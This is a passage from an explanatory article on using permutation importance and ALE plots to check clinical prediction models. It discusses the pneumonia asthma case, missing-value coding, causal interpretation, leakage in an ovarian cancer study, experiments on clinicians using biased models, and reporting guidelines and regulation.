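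Analysts can also restrict which features may interact. *Prediction of Blood Transfusion Need and Dose* combines monotonic constraints with a list of permitted interactions in a model for patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The list is meant to allow only pairs of features with stable and interpretable effects. It also makes ALE plots easier to read, because a changing mix of patients cannot alter the shape of the log-odds curve for a feature with no permitted interactions.

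Removing a suspicious feature may not stop the model from relying on similar information. For example, if the analyst deletes the marker for missing ethnicity, the retrained model may use other gaps in the record instead. After retraining, the analyst should recompute the importance scores and curves and compare the accuracy of the original and retrained models.

The final check also needs patients whose data were not used to make the corrections. An analyst who keeps adjusting a model until its curves look right on one holdout set has effectively trained it on that set. The curves may then match the clinicians' expectations in those patients but not in others.

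### Measuring clinicians' agreement

Researchers can measure how far clinicians agree with a model by asking them to rate features without seeing its ranking. In *Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes*, four internists and a cardiologist scored 30 features for clinical relevance from 1 to 5, without knowing the model's ranking or the reason for the exercise. The researchers drew the features at random from the model's top 20, from ranks 20 to 50 and from the remainder. Including low-ranked features is important because physicians might consider almost everything in a medical record relevant. Their scores agree with the model's ranking only if they are lower for lower-ranked features.

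*Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping* used a similar design for models that identify conditions from hospital notes. Clinicians rated 50 phrases and 50 coded medical concepts from 0 (unrelated to the condition) to 3 (a direct indicator), without knowing where each one came from. The study collected 300 ratings, an average of three per feature. The clinicians rated only the five most relevant phrases and concepts for each condition, so their ratings could be used to compare two methods but not to check whether clinicians and a model agreed on which features were unimportant. The clinicians had also helped to label the notes, so they were not fully independent judges.

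Neither study used permutation importance or had clinicians judge the direction or shape of a feature's effect. A physician who gives potassium the highest relevance score would do so whether the model's curve was U-shaped, rising or falling. To measure agreement with an ALE plot, researchers could ask each clinician whether risk rises, falls or stays flat across each interval of a feature, then count the intervals in which the model's curve matches.

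For rankings, a common measure is the Spearman correlation. With $n$ features and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$. Suppose a clinician ranks five features from 1 to 5, and the model gives them the ranks 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. This looks like strong agreement, but 8 of the 120 possible orders of five features (7%) would agree with the clinician at least as well. A convincing comparison needs more features or several clinicians.

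With several clinicians, researchers can also measure how well the clinicians agree with one another. If the average correlation between two clinicians is 0.5, a model that also has a correlation of 0.5 with each clinician matches them as closely as they match one another.

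## When agreement or disagreement with medical knowledge misleads

Medical knowledge is mostly about how disease works, but a clinical risk model describes patients who have already received care. A curve that contradicts medical knowledge can therefore describe the data correctly. A model with a serious fault can also produce a plausible ranking or curve.

### The asthma case

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared machine learning methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable if-then rules, one of which predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma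 were less likely to die than others.

Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract about the same project, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, who said the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below the average. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

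The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression also gave asthma a negative coefficient, but the researchers could correct it by changing one number. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by removing the asthma feature, but similar patterns might have remained that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received especially intensive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.

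Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, 11% of whom died. The model adds up one curve for each of 46 features and one surface for each of ten pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. It again associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care.

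Invented figures show how treatment can reverse the apparent effect of a disease:

| | Risk without intensive care | Risk with intensive care | Share given intensive care | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 20% | 5% | 90% | 6.5% |
| No asthma | 12% | 3% | 10% | 11.1% |

A model that predicts a 6.5% risk for patients with asthma is correct given the care they received. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs to know their risk without intensive care, which is 20%. Deleting the asthma term would raise the prediction only to about 11%. Fully correcting the prediction requires data on similar patients who did not receive intensive care, or an expert's estimate of their risk.

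### What the two tools would have shown

The researchers found the asthma pattern with rules and later with an additive model, not with permutation importance or ALE plots. Suppose a model predicts the observed risks in the table and 10% of patients have asthma. Shuffling changes the asthma entry for 18% of patients and moves each of their predictions by 4.6 percentage points. The importance of asthma, measured by the Brier score, is therefore 0.18 × 0.046² = 0.0004. The condition in the earlier example, which affects half of patients and raises their predicted risk by 10 percentage points, scored 0.005, about 13 times as much. Asthma would rank low, and its score would not show that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

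An ALE plot would show the direction, with predicted risk 4.6 points lower for patients with asthma. For a yes-or-no feature, ALE averages the change over all patients, because everyone belongs to one of the two neighbouring categories. This gives the same difference as a partial dependence plot, so ALE does not avoid implausible records in this case.

An analyst who drew ALE plots only for the ten most important features could easily miss asthma. Drawing all 46 curves would take little time. For models with too many terms to inspect, Caruana and colleagues suggest ranking the terms by several measures, including the largest contribution a term makes to any patient's risk. Unlike permutation importance, that measure does not shrink because a condition is rare.

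Even a complete set of curves would not have settled the worry about pregnancy. Pregnancy is not one of the 46 features, but a neural network could partly identify pregnant women by their age and sex. The separate curves for age and sex would barely show such a pattern because they average over many other patients.

### Tests and missing values

Doctors order many tests because they are already worried about a patient, so having a test result can predict the outcome, whatever the result is. Suppose doctors measure lactate in 200 of 1,000 patients. Of those 200, 20% die, compared with 5% of the rest, and the lactate level is unrelated to death. The software records zero for untested patients.

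A calibrated model would predict 20% for any positive lactate value and 5% for zero. Shuffling the whole column gives an importance of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15² = 0.0072, which a reader could take as evidence that lactate levels matter. Shuffling only among the 200 tested patients gives an importance of zero, so all of the importance comes from the decision to order the test. The ALE curve would rise between zero and the lowest measured value and then stay flat. If the hospital began testing everyone, the model would also predict 20% for the 800 low-risk patients.

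The pneumonia data contained real examples of this coding. Most patients had a urea value of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The additive model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

Heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored every rate in that range as zero. The additive model showed high risk at rates of 10 to 30 and 125 to 200.

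An ALE plot with the usual quantile intervals could have hidden this. With 20 intervals, 18 of the 19 inner cut-points would fall on zero, leaving only two intervals. If the remaining cut-point were above 125, one straight line would cover the unmeasured patients, the dangerously low rates and the empty range. The analyst should therefore code missing values separately and plot only the measured ones.

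### When an effect curve has a causal meaning

An effect curve shows how predictions change when the analyst edits a record. Under strong assumptions, it can also show what would happen if someone changed the feature in the patient. In causal notation, $do(X_j = x)$ means that an intervention sets feature $j$ to $x$ for everyone. If the other features are a valid adjustment set, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\setminus j}}\left[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j = x,\ X_{\setminus j}]\right]$$

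The right-hand side is the partial dependence curve of a perfect model. Molnar and colleagues therefore allow partial dependence to be interpreted causally if the model performs well and the remaining features are a valid adjustment set. Under the same conditions, the slope of an ALE curve at a given value is the average causal effect of a small change in the feature among patients who have that value. The whole ALE curve equals the causal curve if the feature has no interactions, but otherwise the two can differ.

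A valid adjustment set accounts for every common cause of the feature and the outcome. For example, smoking can affect both lung function and the risk of a heart attack. If the model leaves out smoking, the curve for lung function includes part of smoking's effect. *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes causal versions of partial dependence and ALE plots for cases where researchers know the network of causes. For most clinical datasets, researchers know only parts of that network.

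The set should also leave out variables through which the feature affects the outcome. Suppose a model adds 0.2 percentage points of risk per unit of BMI and 0.1 points per mmHg of blood pressure, and losing one unit of BMI lowers blood pressure by 1.5 mmHg. The ALE curve for BMI shows a 1-point reduction in risk for a loss of five units, because it holds blood pressure fixed. Even if both coefficients are causally correct, this understates the full reduction, which is 1.75 points because blood pressure also falls by 7.5 mmHg.

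*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show direct effects of this kind on a model's output. It defines a separate plot for the total effect, in which changing one feature also changes the features it influences. That plot requires a causal model of the features as well as the prediction model.

Many features are only markers of disease, so changing them does not necessarily change the patient's risk. A medicine that lowers a fever does not cure the infection causing it. In an example from Zhu and Apley, a model with citrus consumption as its only feature could correctly predict which sailors got scurvy, but boiled citrus juice did not protect them because boiling degrades vitamin C.

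Importance scores have the same limitation. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome and five features, only two of which caused it. A linear model explained 94% of the variance and gave all five features coefficients of similar size, between 0.32 and 0.34 in absolute value. The other three features still helped the model predict the outcome. A permutation importance above zero therefore does not show whether a feature causes the outcome, results from it or does neither.

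The asthma result was misleading for a different reason. It could be a correct causal effect of asthma under hospital care at the time, since asthma led doctors to give treatment that saved lives. Adjusting for common causes would not make it suitable for deciding whom to send home. To decide that, the researchers would have to estimate each patient's risk under home treatment.

### Leakage in an ovarian cancer model

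Alattal and colleagues describe explanations as a way to validate a model by showing that its predictions depend on reliable clinical variables and agree with clinical knowledge. This check can miss leakage, which occurs when a feature contains information that would not be available at the time of prediction, such as the outcome itself.

In *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction*, Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) looked for leakage before training. Their data covered 78,209 women from PLCO, a large US cancer screening trial, and 518 of these women developed ovarian cancer. They removed eight features that recorded later events, including death and age at diagnosis. They then combined the 518 cases with 518 randomly chosen controls and set aside 208 of these women for testing. Their final model had an AUC of 0.84 and classified 76%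 of the test women correctly.

`ph_ovar_sqx`, a feature from a questionnaire, had the highest permutation importance. Shuffling it lowered accuracy by 0.121, which means the model classified about 25 fewer of the 208 women correctly. Age at the same questionnaire ranked second, at 0.023. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi interpret the top feature as gynaecological history that participants reported before diagnosis. They conclude that the leading features are consistent with known risk factors and that this makes the model more biologically plausible.

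The trial's documentation suggests another interpretation. The National Cancer Institute's *Ovary Person (ovar_prsn) Data Dictionary* (2024) defines the feature as a history of ovarian, fallopian tube or peritoneal cancer before the supplemental questionnaire. The institute's *PLCO Supplemental Questionnaire User Guide* states that this questionnaire began in 2006, 13 years into the trial, and that participants completed it a median of nine years after joining. A woman who developed ovarian cancer in her fourth year and completed the questionnaire in her ninth would therefore have a "yes" for this feature because of the same cancer that the model was supposed to predict.

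The dictionary has a separate variable for cancer before the trial. According to SurvivorNet's *Ovarian Cancer Clinical Trial*, a copy of the trial record, the trial excluded people who had already had one of the cancers under study. Most "yes" entries are therefore probably outcomes. Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi kept the feature because it describes events before the questionnaire, but a predictor has to describe events before the diagnosis.

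The questionnaire's date and a woman's age when she completed it may leak information too. Women who died before 2006 could not complete the questionnaire, and women with ovarian cancer were more likely to have died by then. The study filled in missing numbers with the median, so a median value could mark a woman without a questionnaire.

Permutation importance worked well here, because a score five times as high as the next one should prompt an investigation. The problem was hard to see because the feature had a plausible name. An ALE plot would not have raised suspicion either, since a doctor would expect risk to rise with a history of ovarian cancer.

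Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi are also reassured that SHAP and the model's built-in importance ranked the same feature first. But every method would rank a leaking feature highly if the model depended on it. A better check is to compare the date of each entry with the date of diagnosis. If the "yes" entries mostly follow the diagnosis, the researchers should remove the feature and train the model again.

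### Whether ALE gives unbiased effects

ALE plots are not guaranteed to give unbiased estimates of a feature's effect when that feature interacts with others. Çoban and colleagues state that ALE plots provide "unbiased estimates of feature effects", but in their model of ureter blockages after shock-wave treatment in children, interactions made up 32% of the effect of age on the predictions. The strongest was between age and the width of the lower ureter, so the curve for age also depends on how ureter width varies with age among the 122 children used to draw it.

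The curve also includes any error the model makes. Only 75 children in the training hospital had a blockage, and the researchers left out 92 children without one to make the groups closer in size. Leaving out children without a blockage tends to raise the predicted risks, although the researchers later recalibrated the model.

The ALE values for age ran from −0.19 for the youngest children to +0.34 for the oldest. About 8% of the 122 children had a blockage, so reading −0.19 as a difference from the average risk would give the youngest an impossible risk of −11%. Çoban and colleagues say that ALE confirmed their other plots, in which the risk rose from below 10% to above 80% with age. The ALE curve confirmed the direction but rose by only 53 percentage points. It would be more accurate to say that ALE avoids most of the extrapolation that can distort partial dependence plots.

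### Explaining results after seeing them

Two results in the same study were unexpected. Older children had a much higher risk, although earlier studies had reported inconsistent effects of age. The width of the lower ureter was almost as important as age (shuffling width lowered the AUC by 0.140, and shuffling age lowered it by 0.149), yet the average width differed little between children with and without a blockage (3.15 and 3.37 mm, p = 0.27).

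Çoban and colleagues describe the ureter as a bottleneck and suggest that earlier studies missed its effect because they ignored interactions. This explanation is reasonable, but the opposite result would also have been easy to explain. If wide ureters had carried more risk, one could say they let larger fragments enter. The researchers had also used eight feature-selection methods. The one designed to limit the share of false discoveries selected no features, which they attribute to its strict threshold and their moderate sample size.

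Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are easy to find. In their additive model, the risk of death from pneumonia dropped above the age of 100. They suspect overfitting, but mention that people who live so long may have unusually protective genes. The risk also jumped at about 86, either because doctors treat the very old differently or because of an error in the model. They propose training the model on other samples to see whether the jump persists, which is a much better test than whether the explanation sounds convincing.

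Even the usual explanation for the asthma case, that intensive care lowered the death rate, came after the result was known. Caruana and colleagues could not test it because intensive care is not among the 46 features. If intensive care saved the patients with asthma, sending them home would have been dangerous, but some might have been safe at home if they survived because they came to hospital earlier with milder pneumonia.

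The more features a study tests, the more chance results there are to explain. Molnar and colleagues calculate that if researchers test 50 irrelevant features at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear important.

Effect curves are averages, so a curve can also look plausible when the model is wrong for a small subgroup. Separate curves and calibration checks for that subgroup would reveal the errors.

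### Experiments on detecting faulty models

Alattal and colleagues describe a pilot study in which clinicians made diagnoses with help from an AI system. Explanations of individual predictions increased their trust and diagnostic accuracy, but some clinicians relied too much on the system's suggestions. The expert group also saw permutation importance scores in its workshops, but the reported gains are for the explanations of individual predictions.

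In the randomized experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients who had acute respiratory failure. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia from old age. The explanations, heat maps on chest X-rays, highlighted irrelevant areas when the model was biased.

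| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Clinicians often followed a wrong prediction even when the heat map showed that the model relied on the wrong area.

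Readable models may not solve this problem. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. People who could see the model's coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

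The closest evidence on effect curves comes from a study of data scientists. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave them either SHAP or an additive model with plotted curves, and planted faults in the data, such as badly filled missing values. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed.

None of these experiments tested permutation importance or ALE plots, so they do not show how often analysts using these tools would find a leak or an asthma effect. To measure this, researchers could plant known faults in a clinical dataset and randomly assign analysts to work with or without the two tools. They should also include sound models, because otherwise analysts could catch every fault by rejecting every model.

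### The debate over post-hoc explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods are unlikely to help doctors decide about individual patients. An explanation can look reasonable when the prediction is wrong, and doctors have no reliable way to tell when this happens. They recommend thorough internal and external validation and oppose making explainability a requirement for clinical models.

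This criticism applies fully to using an ALE plot to justify one patient's prediction, but less to using it to look for faults before deployment. Such checks can also find faults that external validation misses. If other hospitals also send patients with asthma to intensive care, a model that treats asthma as protective will perform well there too. External validation would confirm its accuracy without revealing the danger of using it to send patients home.

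Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation that matched a complex model everywhere would be as complex as the model, so a simpler one must be wrong in some places. Rudin therefore recommends models that people can read directly and disputes the belief that they are generally less accurate on structured data with meaningful features.

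Simpler models can predict medical outcomes as accurately as more complex ones. On the pneumonia data, the additive model was slightly more accurate than the random forest and boosted trees. Molnar and colleagues cite a study in which random forests, boosting and neural networks predicted abnormal fetal growth no better than logistic regression.

The argument about faithfulness applies less directly to permutation importance and ALE, because each measures a defined property of the model instead of replacing it with a simpler copy. The main danger is therefore what the summary leaves out.

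Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, reject the division into transparent models and black boxes. They point out that even a linear model with ten or more parameters is hard to analyse, and that calling it transparent can give the false impression that it is correct and unbiased. The additive model for hospital readmission in Caruana and colleagues' second example shows how hard such analysis can be. It had more than 4,000 terms, so they discussed the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of examining the full model.

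Biecek and Samek want more research on explanations that help developers question models and find errors, and less emphasis on persuading users to trust the models. They also argue that researchers should test an explanation on the people who will use it. By that standard, the heat-map experiment provides good evidence about clinicians at the bedside but little about analysts who examine a model for weeks.

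For a typical clinical dataset, fitting a readable model first is the best supported approach. If a complex model is clearly more accurate, permutation importance and ALE plots are useful for finding faults in it. Finding no faults is weaker evidence that the model is sound, as the ovarian cancer study shows.

### Reporting guidance and regulation

TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist for regression and machine learning models includes how and when researchers measured each predictor, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performs, both overall and in important subgroups. Stating when each predictor was measured would help readers notice a problem like the one in the ovarian cancer data. The guideline does not prescribe permutation importance, ALE plots or any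 other explanation method.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators issued joint transparency principles for machine learning devices. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, performance and limitations, and, where available, the logic behind its results.

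The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. It also requires human oversight, including measures that help people stay aware that they may rely too much on automated output. Like the American rules, it lets the developer choose the explanation method.
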